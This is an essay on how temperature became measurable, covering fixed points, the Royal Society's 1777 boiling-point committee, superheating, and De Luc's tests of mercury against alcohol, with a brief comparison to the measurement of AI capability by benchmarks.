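# How Temperature Became Measurable, and What Thermometry Can Teach the Measurement of AI Capability

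## What problem did the first thermometer makers face?

A thermometer measures temperature indirectly. In the familiar glass kind, a column of liquid grows longer as it warms, and marks on the glass show how many degrees each length stands for. The instrument's predecessors date from the 1590s, but physicists had no accepted theory of what temperature is until the 1850s. For about 250 years, people built, compared and corrected thermometers without knowing what the degrees stood for physically.

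The first thermometer makers faced a circular problem. To check whether a thermometer was right, they had to compare its reading with the true temperature, but they could learn the true temperature only from a thermometer already known to be right. In 1650 there was no national laboratory that could calibrate their instruments, as there is today.

In *Inventing Temperature*, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang (2004) reconstructs how people arrived at thermometers they had good reason to trust. His chapters cover the boiling point of water, the choice between alcohol, air and mercury as thermometer fluids, the measurement of extreme heat and cold, and the theory of absolute temperature. From this history he concludes more generally that inquirers can begin with a faulty standard and use what they learn from it to correct it, a process he calls epistemic iteration.

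### The problem of nomic measurement

Chang calls the general form of the circle the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "having to do with laws"). NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* lay it out in four steps. Someone wants to measure a quantity X. She cannot observe X directly, so she infers it from a quantity Y that she can observe. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y, written X = f(Y). But she cannot discover or test the form of f by experiment, because that would require values of X, which are what she is trying to get.

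The maker of a mercury thermometer needs a rule for converting the height of the column into a temperature, T. Suppose he marks 0 where the mercury stands in melting ice and 100 where it stands in boiling water, and assume for now that ice always melts, and water always boils, at the same temperature. Let u be the fraction of the distance from the lower mark to the upper one that the column has climbed. The obvious rule, T = 100u, divides the glass into a hundred equal parts. It assumes that mercury expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature. The rule T = 100u² also gives 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and it also rises whenever the column does. But when the mercury is exactly halfway, the first rule gives 50 degrees and the second gives 25. Watching the mercury gives the maker no reason to prefer either rule. To choose between them, he would need an object that he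 knew by some other means to be at 50 degrees.

Checking the thermometer against a second one filled with a different liquid doesn't solve the problem, because the second has its own f, which is just as untested. Mercury and alcohol thermometers with the same two marks disagree at temperatures between those marks. Appealing to theory seems circular. Physicists now have a theoretical reason to prefer gas thermometers, since an ideal gas expands in proportion to absolute temperature. But as José Luis Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, one seems to need a trustworthy thermometer to establish that a real gas behaves this way. Similarly, no law about temperature can be applied until somebody has settled how to measure temperature, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the choice of thermometric fluid affects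 whether such laws come out true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen discusses this circle as the "problem of coordination".

Length is much easier to measure than temperature. A ruler maker can check that rods match by holding them against one another, then lay them end to end to build a scale of equal units. In 1920, the physicist Norman Campbell called this kind of measurement fundamental. Temperatures do not add up in this way. Pouring a cup of water at 40 degrees into another cup at 40 degrees just gives more water at 40 degrees. Anyone who wants equal units of temperature has to get them through something else, such as the volume of mercury, and must then rely on the law connecting that quantity to temperature.

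How serious the problem is depends on what one takes temperature to be, and the NYU notes list four views. An operationalist holds that each type of thermometer defines its own temperature, so mercury and alcohol instruments cannot contradict each other because they measure different things. A simple conventionalist picks any one instrument and declares it correct by definition. A more sophisticated conventionalist picks the instrument that makes the laws of heat simplest. The problem is hardest for a realist, who believes that temperature is an objective property and that at most one type of thermometer gives its true values.

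The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that conventionalism makes the choice of standard arbitrary and static, whereas in practice people choose standards on empirical grounds and later replace them with ones they judge more accurate. The objection seems right against the simple version of conventionalism, but it is weaker against the sophisticated version, since experiments can change people's minds about which instrument yields the simplest laws.

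### From the hand to the thermometer

Before there were instruments, people judged hotter and colder by touch. Touch works well enough for most purposes, but it can give contradictory results. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold for a little while, then puts both in the same bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

A thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter, but not by how much. Galileo made the most famous one in the 1590s, using a principle that Hero of Alexandria and Philo of Byzantium had described in antiquity. *Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) explains how it works. A glass bulb full of air sits at the top of a thin tube, and the foot of the tube stands in a vessel of water, with some water drawn up inside. Warming the bulb raises the pressure of the air in it and pushes the water down,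 while cooling lets the water rise. The level therefore moves the opposite way from the liquid in a modern thermometer. Because the vessel is open to the atmosphere, changes in air pressure with the weather also move the water.

People could begin to trust the thermoscope, a tube of water, because it agreed with their hands in plain cases, such as fire being hotter than snow. Once they had some trust in it, they could believe it over their hands in doubtful cases, such as the lukewarm bowl. In a passage quoted in NYU's notes on the opening chapter of *Inventing Temperature*, Chang says the new standard must agree sufficiently with the old one but may contradict it here and there, and he insists that the new standard is not deduced from the old.

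At this stage the maker needs to assume only one thing about f, that the level always moves in the same direction as the heat increases. Even this assumption can fail. Water is densest at about 4 °C, so in a tube that relied on the expansion of water, the level would fall as the water warmed from freezing to 4 °C and rise after that, giving the same reading for two different temperatures. Galileo's instrument avoids this problem because it relies on the expansion of the air in its bulb.

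A thermometer assigns numbers to temperature, and the differences between those numbers are meant to show how much hotter one thing is than another. A thermoscope shows only that one thing is hotter. David Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, describes this as a contrast between cardinal and ordinal differences. Seventeenth-century writers did not distinguish between the two words. Robert Boyle, for example, used "thermometer", "thermoscope" and "weather-glass" interchangeably.

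Thermometer makers tried early on to put numbers on temperature. Santorio Santorio, a professor of medicine at Padua and a contemporary of Galileo, packed snow around the bulb to find the highest point the water would reach and held a candle flame to it to find the lowest, so that he could mark off the distance between them. In 1654 Ferdinando II de' Medici, Grand Duke of Tuscany, introduced sealed glass tubes of alcohol, which ended the interference from air pressure. Machin describes a spiral thermometer from Florence with 420 enamel marks, its scale set by snow and by the hottest day in the city.

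But marks on the glass do not by themselves turn a thermoscope into a thermometer. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that he could not find out what the degrees on existing instruments meant, since makers had graduated them "by Standards kept by each particular Workman". A Royal Society thermometer from around the 1720s has "very hot" at 5 degrees and freezing at 65. One from 1754, now in Utrecht, carries eighteen scales side by side so that its owner could convert between them, but this did not show that the degrees on any of them were equal steps of temperature.

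### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens introduced terms for this difference in 1946. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing information about the things measured.

The readings of a thermoscope are ordinal, which means they give only the order of temperatures. They can show that boiling water is hotter than melting ice, and any other numbers that kept the same order could replace them.

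On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Multiplying the numbers by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in the conversion to Fahrenheit (°F = °C × 9/5 + 32), preserves the ratios between differences. For example, the step from 10 to 20 °C is a third of the step from 50 to 80 °C. In Fahrenheit, these steps are 18 degrees (50 to 68) and 54 degrees (122 to 176), so the first is still a third of the second.

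Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes their ratios. The ratio of 60 °C to 30 °C is 2, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.63. Water at 60 °C is not twice as hot as water at 30 °C, because the Celsius zero is only the point where ice melts. Ratios are meaningful only on a ratio scale, where zero is the lowest possible value of the quantity. The kelvin scale is a ratio scale, and on it the two temperatures are 333.15 and 303.15, so the warmer water has an absolute temperature about 10 per cent higher.

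The rules T = 100u and T = 100u² put all temperatures in the same order but give different sizes for nearly every interval. A thermometer maker with no way to choose between them had only what Stevens calls an ordinal scale, whatever marks he engraved on the glass.

### From the 1590s to 2019

Most of the dates below come from Machin, and the date for the Royal Society committee comes from NYU. A fixed point is a reproducible phenomenon, such as the melting of ice, that people assume always occurs at the same temperature and use to anchor a scale.

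| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1590s | Galileo builds a thermoscope |
| Early 1600s | Santorio and others add scales |
| 1654 | Ferdinando II introduces the sealed alcohol thermometer |
| 1724 | Daniel Fahrenheit publishes papers on his mercury thermometers and their scale |
| 1741 | Anders Celsius introduces a hundred-degree scale, with boiling water at 0 and melting ice at 100; others soon turn it round |
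| 1776 | The Royal Society of London forms a committee on fixed points |
| 1847 | Henri Victor Regnault publishes his comparisons of gas thermometers |
| 1850s | William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, and James Joule develop absolute temperature, which does not depend on any particular substance |
| 1927 | An international conference adopts the first International Temperature Scale |
| 1954 | The kelvin becomes a base unit, with 273.16 K as the temperature at which ice, liquid water and vapour coexist |
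| 1990 | The International Temperature Scale now in use replaces that of 1968 |
| 20 May 2019 | A new definition ties the kelvin to a fixed value of the Boltzmann constant, 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin |

Good thermometers came well before a good theory of temperature. Machin judges that by about 1800 makers had standardised their instruments enough for reliable work, though the numbers on the scales were still arbitrary. Thomson and Joule's work came half a century later, and the official unit of temperature depended on the behaviour of one substance, water, until 2019.

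### Scales of AI capability

People who measure artificial intelligence have lately taken an interest in this history. Their basic instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Ihle and Bynke (2026), in *a benchmark is a sensor*, compare it to a sensor with a limited range, since it cannot separate two models that both fail all its tasks or both solve them all. Researchers therefore combine results from many benchmarks or tasks into a numerical scale of capability, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a statistical method for doing so. This raises a question that thermometer makers also faced, whether ten points at the bottom of the scale represent the same amount as ten points at the top. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the "y" is the vertical axis of a progress chart), argues that no existing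 measure is an interval scale of capability, but he cites Chang's *Inventing Temperature* for the hope that AI capability might yet become measurable as temperature did. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* makes a complaint similar to Halley's, that leaderboards publish scores without specifying what scale they are on. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, recommends the history of measurement as an initial guide, and staff at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, have held a book club on *Inventing Temperature*. Like the first thermometer makers, people who measure AI have to infer something they cannot observe from something they can, with no independent values to check the inference against. It is much less clear that they have a starting point as dependable as melting ice, or that capability is a single quantity, as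 temperature turned out to be.

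## How could anyone know that a fixed point was fixed?

A thermometer maker who marks his glass in melting ice and boiling water has to trust that both are fixed points. Early makers disagreed about which phenomena were fixed, and they tried many. The table shows a selection from Chang's list, reproduced in NYU's notes.

| Date | Who | Proposed fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| c. 1640 | Accademia del Cimento, Florence | The most severe winter cold and the greatest summer heat |
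| c. 1660 | Otto von Guericke | The first night frost |
| c. 1665 | Robert Boyle | Congealing oil of aniseed, or freezing distilled water |
| 1688 | Joachim Dalencé | Freezing water and melting butter, or ice and deep cellars |
| 1693 | Edmond Halley | Deep caves and boiling alcohol |
| 1701 | Isaac Newton | Melting snow and the heat of blood |
| c. 1727 | John Fowler | Freezing water, and the hottest water that a hand held still can endure |
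| 1741 | J. B. Micheli du Crest | The cellars of the Paris Observatory and boiling water |
| 1771 | *Encyclopædia Britannica* | Freezing water and congealing wax |

Halley (1693) complained in *An Account of Several Experiments* that every workman kept his own standard. He explained that a reading meant something only to people who owned a thermometer of the same make, and that nobody had shown how to make two instruments agree without putting them side by side. A good fixed point would solve this, because makers in London and Paris could mark their thermometers separately, provided that the point was the same temperature in both cities.

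### Catching a moving point without a scale

A thermoscope, which shows changes in temperature without measuring them in degrees, is enough to check whether a point is fixed, because the check only has to detect a difference. It doesn't require a finished thermometer, which would need fixed points of its own. For example, someone can dip an unmarked tube of alcohol into melting butter, scratch the glass at the liquid's level, and do the same next week with butter from another dairy. If the liquid doesn't line up with the scratch, either the two butters melted at different temperatures or the tube has changed.

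Halley ran a test of this kind. He filled a glass bulb with spirit of wine (alcohol), leaving a neck about 30 inches long, and heated it in a pan of water. The spirit began to bubble "in the instant it reached a certain Mark on the Neck". He took the bulb out until the spirit cooled and sank, then put it back, and the spirit bubbled again at the same mark. He concluded that the boiling of spirit would make a good upper limit for a scale. But he also saw that stronger and weaker spirits boil at different heats, so makers would all have to use highly purified spirit. For the lower limit, he distrusted freezing points and preferred places deep underground. Edme Mariotte had found that neither summer heat nor winter cold had any effect in the caves under the Paris Observatory.

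Missing an earlier mark is stronger evidence that something has changed than returning to it is that the point is fixed. If the liquid returns to the scratch, the point may be fixed, or it may have moved while the tube drifted by the same amount. Halley had heard that spirit expands less as it ages, which would cause such drift. A point can also be steady in one place but unusable elsewhere. The temperature of the Paris cellar hardly changes through the year, but a cellar in a colder country stays at a different temperature, so a maker there would have to travel to Paris to mark his glass.

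Some candidates for a fixed point failed at once. The Florentine makers used summer heat, which the Encyclopædia Britannica of 1797 called "too variable and undetermined". Freezing water proved a better fixed point than Halley expected. Water can stay liquid for a while after cooling below its freezing point, which might have ruled it out. But according to the ninth edition of the Encyclopædia Britannica, Fahrenheit showed that the water's temperature when ice began to form was always the same, however far it had cooled first.

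It was much harder to tell whether water boiled at a fixed temperature. Halley put a bulb of mercury in boiling water and could not see the mercury rise any higher when the water boiled violently than when it first began to boil. Newton disagreed. On the scale he published in 1701, water begins to boil at 33 degrees and boils vehemently at 34 to 34.5, a spread that *Royal Society committee on thermometry* puts at about 5 to 8 °F. Some instrument makers agreed with Newton. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s by George Adams, instrument maker to George III, that is marked "begins to boyle" at about 204 °F and "water boyles vehemently" at 212 °F.

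### The Royal Society committee

In 1776 the Royal Society appointed seven men to determine how to set the fixed points of thermometers. Henry Cavendish chaired the committee, and its members included the Genevan Jean-André De Luc, perhaps Europe's leading authority on thermometers, who had tested which fluid to put in them. *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* (Heberden, Planta and colleagues, 1777) opens with the observation that even the best makers differed by two or three degrees Fahrenheit in where they placed the boiling point. When the committee put several makers' thermometers in the same steam, the highest and lowest readings differed by 3¼ °F.

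Part of this variation came from the weather. Water boils at a higher temperature when atmospheric pressure is higher, and a barometer measures that pressure by the height of a column of mercury. Fahrenheit noticed the effect but overestimated it. De Luc measured it at many heights above sea level and found that a rise in the barometer from 29½ to 30½ inches raises the boiling point by 1.59 °F. If one maker marked the boiling point on a fair day and another on a stormy day, their marks could therefore differ by more than a degree without either making a mistake.

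The committee told makers to mark the boiling point in steam when the barometer stood at 29.8 inches, and gave them a table of corrections for other pressures. If the barometer stands at 29 inches, for example, the 212° mark has to go higher than the observed point by seven thousandths of the distance between freezing and boiling. On a tube where that distance is 11 inches, the correction is 0.077 inches. The committee chose 29.8 inches largely for convenience, because it put the new boiling point exactly three-quarters of a degree above De Luc's on his own scale. Any other pressure would have worked as long as everybody used the same one.

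The other cause was the mercury in the stem. If a maker dips only the bulb in boiling water, the mercury in the tube above stays cooler, and so takes up less room than it should. Mercury expands by about 1/11,500 of its volume for each degree Fahrenheit. Suppose that a length of stem worth 180 degrees sticks out of the water and is 100 degrees cooler than the bulb. The reading is then too low by

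180 × 100 / 11,500 ≈ 1.6 °F.

To prevent this, the committee used a tall covered pot with a small chimney and pushed the thermometer down through the lid until steam surrounded nearly all the mercury.

They then tested how steady the boiling point was in such a pot, much as Halley had tested his spirit. They had no thermometer they knew to be correct, but they only needed to see whether the mercury returned to the same place. Their most widely spaced scale had 2½ degrees to the inch, so a tenth of a degree was about a millimetre of glass.

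With the bulb under water, the readings were fairly consistent, but there were irregularities. Boiling the water fast rather than gently usually changed the reading by no more than a tenth of a degree. But when the fire reached nearly four inches up the side of a short pot, the thermometer read lower in fast boiling than in slow, the opposite of what De Luc had found earlier. Each extra inch of water above the bulb raised the reading by about 0.06 °F, only half the expected effect of the added pressure. Readings from the same thermometer, in the same water on the same day, could differ by half a degree.

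With the bulb in steam, most of this variation went away. The speed of boiling never changed the reading by more than a tenth of a degree, and usually did not change it at all. The depth of the water made no noticeable difference, and neither did moving the bulb from 3 inches below the lid to 21. But the steam had to be free of air, so the committee laid a loose tin plate over the chimney. If they removed the plate when the lid fitted badly, the reading immediately fell by several degrees.

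Even after the committee corrected for the barometer, the readings in steam differed from one day to another, mostly by less than a quarter of a degree but once by 0.65. The committee decided that the water could not be the whole explanation, because a change in the water should have moved all the thermometers equally, and they did not all move equally. They wrote, "We do not at all know what this difference could be owing to."

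### De Luc's airless water

De Luc knew how odd boiling could be because he had studied it for years before he joined the committee. *De Luc's work on boiling*, one of the supplements to Chang's paper, describes the experiments he published in 1772. He had noticed that water gets more than a degree hotter between the first bubbles and a full boil, and he wanted to know which temperature marked "true ebullition". He reasoned that bubbles of steam form in the thin layer of water touching the hot bottom of the pot, so this layer must be hotter than the rest. The layer was too thin to hold a thermometer, so he let small drops of water fall into hot oil and estimated from how they exploded that water has to reach about 112 °C for true ebullition.

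This seemed to him too strange to rely on, so he tried to bring a whole flask of water to the temperature of its hottest layer. He used a flask with a neck about a centimetre wide, so that little heat would escape from the surface, and warmed it slowly in an oil bath. The water boiled in large, occasional bubbles, some of which threw water out of the flask, while its temperature varied between 100 °C and a little over 103 °C. After some time it settled at 101.9 °C.

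Dissolved air was another complication. When ordinary water is heated, the air comes out as small bubbles. Water evaporates into these bubbles, and they swell and rise, so the water seems to boil before it reaches De Luc's true ebullition. To remove the air, he boiled the water, sealed it hot in a glass tube, and let it cool and shrink, which left a vacuum that drew out more air. Shaking also helped. But when he put in a thermometer, air went in with it, so he started again with the thermometer already sealed inside and shook the flask for four weeks. He kept shaking it as he went about his days: "I ate, I read, I wrote, I saw my friends." This water stayed liquid at 97.5 °C in a vacuum. Under ordinary atmospheric pressure it reached 112.2 °C and then exploded into steam.

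The figure of 112.2 depends on extending the scale above its top mark, which nobody had yet justified. Even without that extension, the mercury rising past the mark showed that the water was hotter than ordinary boiling water.

The result made it hard for De Luc to say what true boiling was, and he never settled the question. Water free of air boils in explosions and has no steady temperature, but if true boiling is the ordinary kind seen in a kitchen, then the boiling point is a property of water with air in it.

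### Glass, metal and the superheating race

The temperature at which water boils depends on the vessel as well as the water. In the 1810s the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that water boiled at 100.000 °C in a metal vessel and at 101.232 °C in a glass one. According to NYU's notes, adding powdered glass to the glass vessel lowered the boiling temperature to 100.329 °C, and adding iron filings lowered it to 100.000 °C. Gay-Lussac thought that water sticks to glass more than to metal, and that steam has to overcome this adhesion as well as the pressure of the air.

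*19th-century theories of boiling* describes how the Genevan physicist François Marcet tested this idea in 1842. He expected that adding bits of metal to a glass vessel would lower the boiling temperature, but not all the way to that of a metal vessel. The lowest he could get was 100.2 °C, not the 100 °C Gay-Lussac had reported. He also expected water to boil below 100 °C in a vessel whose surface it clung to even less than to metal. It boiled at 99.85 °C in a glass vessel scattered with drops of sulphur and at 99.7 °C in one coated with shellac. This was a little embarrassing for physicists, who had used metal vessels to set the upper fixed point because they believed water could not boil at a lower temperature under the same pressure.

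Others tried instead to see how hot water could get without boiling, which physicists call superheating. *The superheating race* reports their results. Marcet passed 105 °C in glass in which he had boiled sulphuric acid. In 1846 François Donny reached 137 °C with airless water. In 1861 Louis Dufour reached 178 °C with drops of water floating in other liquids, without removing the air from the water. In 1869 Georg Krebs reached an estimated 200 °C. Dufour's drops touched no solid, so water clinging to the vessel could not be the main cause of superheating.

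Chang repeated several of these experiments in a modern laboratory and got similar results, so the original findings were probably not due to faulty instruments. In the tests of different vessels reported in *More on experiment 2, and related phenomena*, water boiled at 101 °C or above in Pyrex glass and at as little as 99 °C in metal. It once reached 106 °C in a ceramic mug, but he could not reproduce this. Water from which he had removed the air reached 108 to 109 °C before it burst into steam.

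The experimenters had calibrated their thermometers on the assumption that water boils at 100 °C, and then used them to show that it often does not. The calibration could still work, because a thermometer maker needs only one kind of boiling that he can recognise and repeat, at a temperature regular enough to mark on the glass. *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* points out that the extreme temperatures all came before boiling started, and that the water cooled as soon as it boiled steadily. De Luc's water reached 112 °C without boiling, but the highest temperature he recorded during boiling was 103 °C.

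Superheating was also easy to avoid. Metal filings, chalk or charcoal in the water prevented it. Even without them, water that still held its usual dissolved air boiled close to 100 °C in a slightly rough or dirty pot. The committee used metal pots in its trials, so it avoided the worst of the problem. In glass vessels, the boiling temperature still varied by about a degree, which is a lot for an instrument meant to show tenths of a degree.

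### Why steam was steadier

Cavendish had a theory, which he left unpublished, of why steam should give a more reliable fixed point than boiling water. *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* sets it out alongside De Luc's replies. Cavendish held that water in contact with steam or air turns into steam as soon as it passes a certain temperature, which depends only on the pressure. Water that touches neither can get much hotter. When a bubble of steam rises through overheated water, the water at the bubble's wall is in contact with steam, so it evaporates. Evaporation uses up heat, which cools the wall to the boiling point. The steam therefore comes out at the boiling point even when the water around it is hotter.

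De Luc objected that the steam and the water mix thoroughly before the steam escapes, so each should affect the other's temperature. To answer him, Cavendish would have had to calculate whether evaporation cools a steam bubble faster than the surrounding water heats it, which he had no way to do. De Luc also asked what would stop the steam from cooling further once it had left the water. Cavendish replied that steam free of air turns back into water as soon as it cools below the boiling point. But De Luc had seen vapour in an open-necked vessel cool without condensing.

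They went ahead without needing to resolve this. De Luc wrote to Cavendish in February 1777, "Let us then, Sir, proceed with immediate tests without dwelling on causes." The tests favoured steam, and the committee recommended it as the most accurate method, while still allowing two others that used water. Marcet supplied stronger evidence 65 years later. Even when he superheated the boiling water to more than 105 °C, the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100 °C.

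The explanation that physicists came to accept rests on the pressure of water vapour. If water evaporates into a closed space until no more will evaporate, the vapour is "saturated". Around 1757 Cavendish's father, Lord Charles Cavendish, found that the pressure of saturated vapour depends only on its temperature. Enlarging the space lets more water evaporate until the pressure returns to its previous value, but warming the space raises the pressure. Regnault's measurements of 1847 give 3.62 inches of mercury at 50 °C, 13.96 at 80 °C and 29.92 at 100 °C. The last figure is the normal pressure of the atmosphere because makers had put the 100° mark where water boils at about that pressure. Since each pressure corresponds to a single temperature, saturated steam at a known barometer reading can have only one temperature, whether the pot was rough or smooth and whether the water boiled quietly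 or explosively.

Thermometer makers did not need a settled theory of boiling. In the 1860s and 1870s, Désiré Gernez argued that pockets of air set off boiling, while Charles Tomlinson argued that specks of solid matter did. A physics textbook of 1904 still treated the question as open, but the answer made no difference to the steam point.

De Luc's question about steam cooling below the boiling point came up again in December 1880, when the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken read a paper on dust, fogs and clouds. Aitken let steam from a boiler into a large glass vessel. The steam formed a dense white cloud when the vessel held ordinary air, but no fog when he had first filtered the air through cotton wool. Steam needs something to condense on, which in ordinary air is dust. Without dust, it can cool well below the temperature at which it normally condenses.

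Chang concludes that the steam point is no more fixed than the boiling point of liquid water. He argues that steam behaved as Cavendish said it would because the air around it was dusty, and nobody had thought to filter it. This may be too strong. Chang notes that the committee's pot always had a water surface in contact with the steam, though he doubts that this would be enough to keep the temperature steady throughout a large body of steam. Aitken thought that in a world without dust, vapour would condense on every solid surface, including grass and clothes. A thermometer's bulb is one such surface, and steam condensing on it would warm it back towards the boiling point. So dust was probably only one of the things that kept the steam point steady.

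### Three ways to defend a fixed point

NYU's notes list three ways Chang draws from this history of dealing with a fixed point that turns out to vary: remove the cause of the variation, correct for it, or ignore it and hope it goes away. The committee did all three. They removed the error from the stem by surrounding the mercury with steam, and they used a table to correct for air pressure. They could not explain the differences from one day to the next, so they reported them and went ahead.

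Ignoring the variation was reasonable here, because a quarter of a degree was small next to the 3¼-degree difference between makers. It mattered even less for most uses, because an error at the boiling point shrinks in proportion towards the freezing point. A mark that is 1½ °F out at 212 °F causes an error of only half a degree at 92 °F. Waiting for an explanation would have left everyone with worse thermometers. But ignoring a small variation is risky, because it can be a sign of a large one. De Luc's work on superheating began with a difference of about a degree between gentle and vigorous boiling, and it ended with water that exploded at 112 °C.

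Chang wrote that if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, "they must be manufactured". Granados Mateo explains that this does not make the boiling point a mere convention. People learned how to arrange the pot, the pressure and the thermometer so that the mercury would return to the same place, but whether any arrangement would work depended on nature.

Thermometer makers also had some luck. Ordinary water contains dissolved air and ordinary air contains dust, so makers got usable fixed points without knowing the role of either. Chang calls this "serendipitous robustness". The conditions that kept the points steady did not depend on anybody's theory, so the points could survive when theories changed. De Luc thought of boiling as water becoming saturated with "fire", and later physicists could abandon that idea and keep using the steam point. Chang suggests that middle-level regularities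 generally last better than either high-level theories or the reports of the senses, since people interpret what they sense through changing theories.

Luck explains how thermometry started better than it explains how it continued. By the middle of the nineteenth century, experimenters knew how to prevent superheating deliberately and no longer had to rely on dirt in the vessel. Impurity doesn't always help, and many of the fixed points now in use are the freezing points of pure metals, such as tin (505.078 K) and zinc (692.677 K). According to Machin, the temperature of the tin point is uncertain by only five thousandths of a kelvin. The international scale of 1927 used the boiling point of water, but the scale of 1990 uses the triple point, at which ice, liquid water and vapour exist together. This happens at only one pressure, so experimenters don't need a barometer.

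## Which thermometric fluid gives the true temperature?

Once makers could reproduce the ice point and the steam point, they still had to mark the degrees between them, and most divided that length of glass into equal parts. Because liquids expand differently, thermometers marked this way but filled with different liquids agree at 0 and 100 °C but not in between. NYU's notes give the readings of three such thermometers in the same baths.

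| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Water stands out because it hardly expands just above freezing. Mercury looks regular only because whoever drew up the table chose baths in which the mercury stood at even steps. *The Problem of Coordination* (2025) points out that mercury appears to expand unevenly if alcohol is the standard, and vice versa.

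People had tried many fluids by the middle of the eighteenth century. Freundlich, in *La mesure de la température*, lists linseed oil, olive oil, petroleum and salt water among them, though only air, mercury and alcohol became serious contenders. Fahrenheit's instruments led most physicists to adopt mercury, while the French kept to alcohol for longer because René-Antoine Réaumur, their leading authority, had used it. At first everyone assumed that these fluids expanded evenly. According to *Difficulties and Refinements*, a history of the thermometer, people recognised from about 1740 that mercury and alcohol do not expand in proportion to each other. Micheli du Crest compared the two, but he took for granted that alcohol expanded evenly.

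An operationalist can accept all three columns, but then a chemist who reports that something melts at 50 degrees has to specify which kind of degree he means. Every law about heat also needs a version for each fluid. The conventionalist view, that the standard is a matter of choice, lasted a long time. Robert Dixon's *A Treatise on Heat* (1849), a textbook for Dublin students, has a compulsory section headed "Measure of Temperature necessarily arbitrary". *High Temperatures*, a manual from the early twentieth century, still describes temperature as "merely comparable with respect to a scale arbitrarily chosen". De Luc was a realist, and he looked for an experiment to determine which fluid was right.

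### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc needed something that he knew to be at 50 degrees without using a thermometer, and he made it by mixing. If someone pours equal weights of ice-cold water and boiling water into an insulated vessel, the mixture should end up halfway between them, at 50 °C. Other proportions give other temperatures. With *h* parts of boiling water and *c* parts of ice-cold water, by weight, the mixture should be at

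T = 100 × h / (h + c),

so one part of boiling water to nine of cold gives 10 °C. A thermometer that reads 10 in that mixture, 50 in the equal one, and so on up the scale is a correct thermometer.

Freundlich credits the first use of this test to Brook Taylor, the mathematician of the Taylor series, who reported in 1723 that a linseed oil thermometer passed it, but gave no figures. Joseph Black did the same for mercury in 1760. De Luc was the first to apply the test systematically to many fluids, in his 1772 book, which also contains his work on boiling.

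De Luc used a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling. He wrote the calculated temperatures in forms such as z + 5 and z + 10, where z is the unknown amount of heat already in melting ice. His mercury thermometer read 69.4 in the mixture that should have been at 70, 48.7 at 50, 28.7 at 30, and 9.3 at 10. Its readings were always low, by at most 1.4 degrees. For each step of five calculated degrees, the mercury moved 5.3 degrees near boiling and 4.6 near freezing, so by this test mercury expands slightly faster when it is hot.

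The other liquids did worse. NYU's notes list their readings in the mixture that should have been halfway, and the last column converts them to Celsius.

| Thermometer | Reading (out of 80) | Equivalent in °C |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated temperature | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Mercury | 38.6 | 48.3 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 | 47.3 |
| Camomile oil | 37.2 | 46.5 |
| Thyme oil | 37.0 | 46.3 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 | 43.6 |
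| Spirit (alcohol) | 33.7 | 42.1 |
| Water | 19.2 | 24.0 |

De Luc was delighted with mercury and wrote, "Certainly nature gave us this mineral" for making thermometers. In 1776 two members of the Paris Academy, reviewing a priest's proposal to reform Réaumur's scale, wrote that spirit thermometers would have to be abandoned because they were less precise than mercury ones. By about 1800 most physicists had settled on mercury.

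But the method depends on De Luc's assumption that warming a given weight of water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, whether the water is cold or hot. In modern terms, he assumed that water's specific heat is constant.

It is easy to see how much depends on this. In the equal mixture, the hot water cools from 100 to the final temperature T, and the cold water warms from 0 to T. Suppose that each degree below T takes an amount of heat *a*, and each degree above T an amount *b*. The heat that the hot water loses equals the heat that the cold water gains, so

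a × T = b × (100 − T).

If a and b are equal, T is 50. If b is 7 per cent smaller than a, T is a little over 48, as the mercury thermometer showed, and mercury was right. If b is 27 per cent smaller, T is about 42, and alcohol was right. Comparing a with b requires measuring how much heat it takes to warm water by one degree at different temperatures. But that measurement needs a thermometer whose degrees are equal, which is what the experiment was supposed to find.

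The calculation also assumes that no heat escapes during mixing. If some did, the mixture was cooler than De Luc calculated, and his thermometers were more accurate than they seemed.

### Two theories of caloric, two opposite corrections

De Luc had no particular reason to doubt his assumption in 1772. Over the next thirty years, people found reasons to doubt it in the theory of heat, but they disagreed about the direction of his error.

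Most of these theorists held that heat is a material fluid, which they called caloric, or that such a fluid causes it. Followers of William Irvine, who had worked with Black in Glasgow, thought of a body as a bucket of caloric. The level of the liquid is the body's temperature and the width of the bucket is its capacity for heat, so the amount of caloric equals the capacity multiplied by the temperature, measured from the point where the body contains no caloric. If the amount of liquid stays the same, the level drops when the bucket gets wider and rises when it gets narrower.

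John Dalton applied this to De Luc's mixtures in his *New System of Chemical Philosophy* (1808). He thought that a body's heat capacity grows as it expands. Mixing water at 32 °F with water at 212 °F shrinks the total volume by about one part in 90, so he reasoned that the capacity falls and the temperature rises, which makes the mixture hotter than the true midpoint of 122 °F. De Luc's mercury thermometer had read about 119 °F in this mixture, so it would have to read even less at the true midpoint. Dalton thought it might read as low as 110 °F. Until someone settled how the specific heat of water varies, he wrote, "it is of little use to mix water of 32° and 212°".

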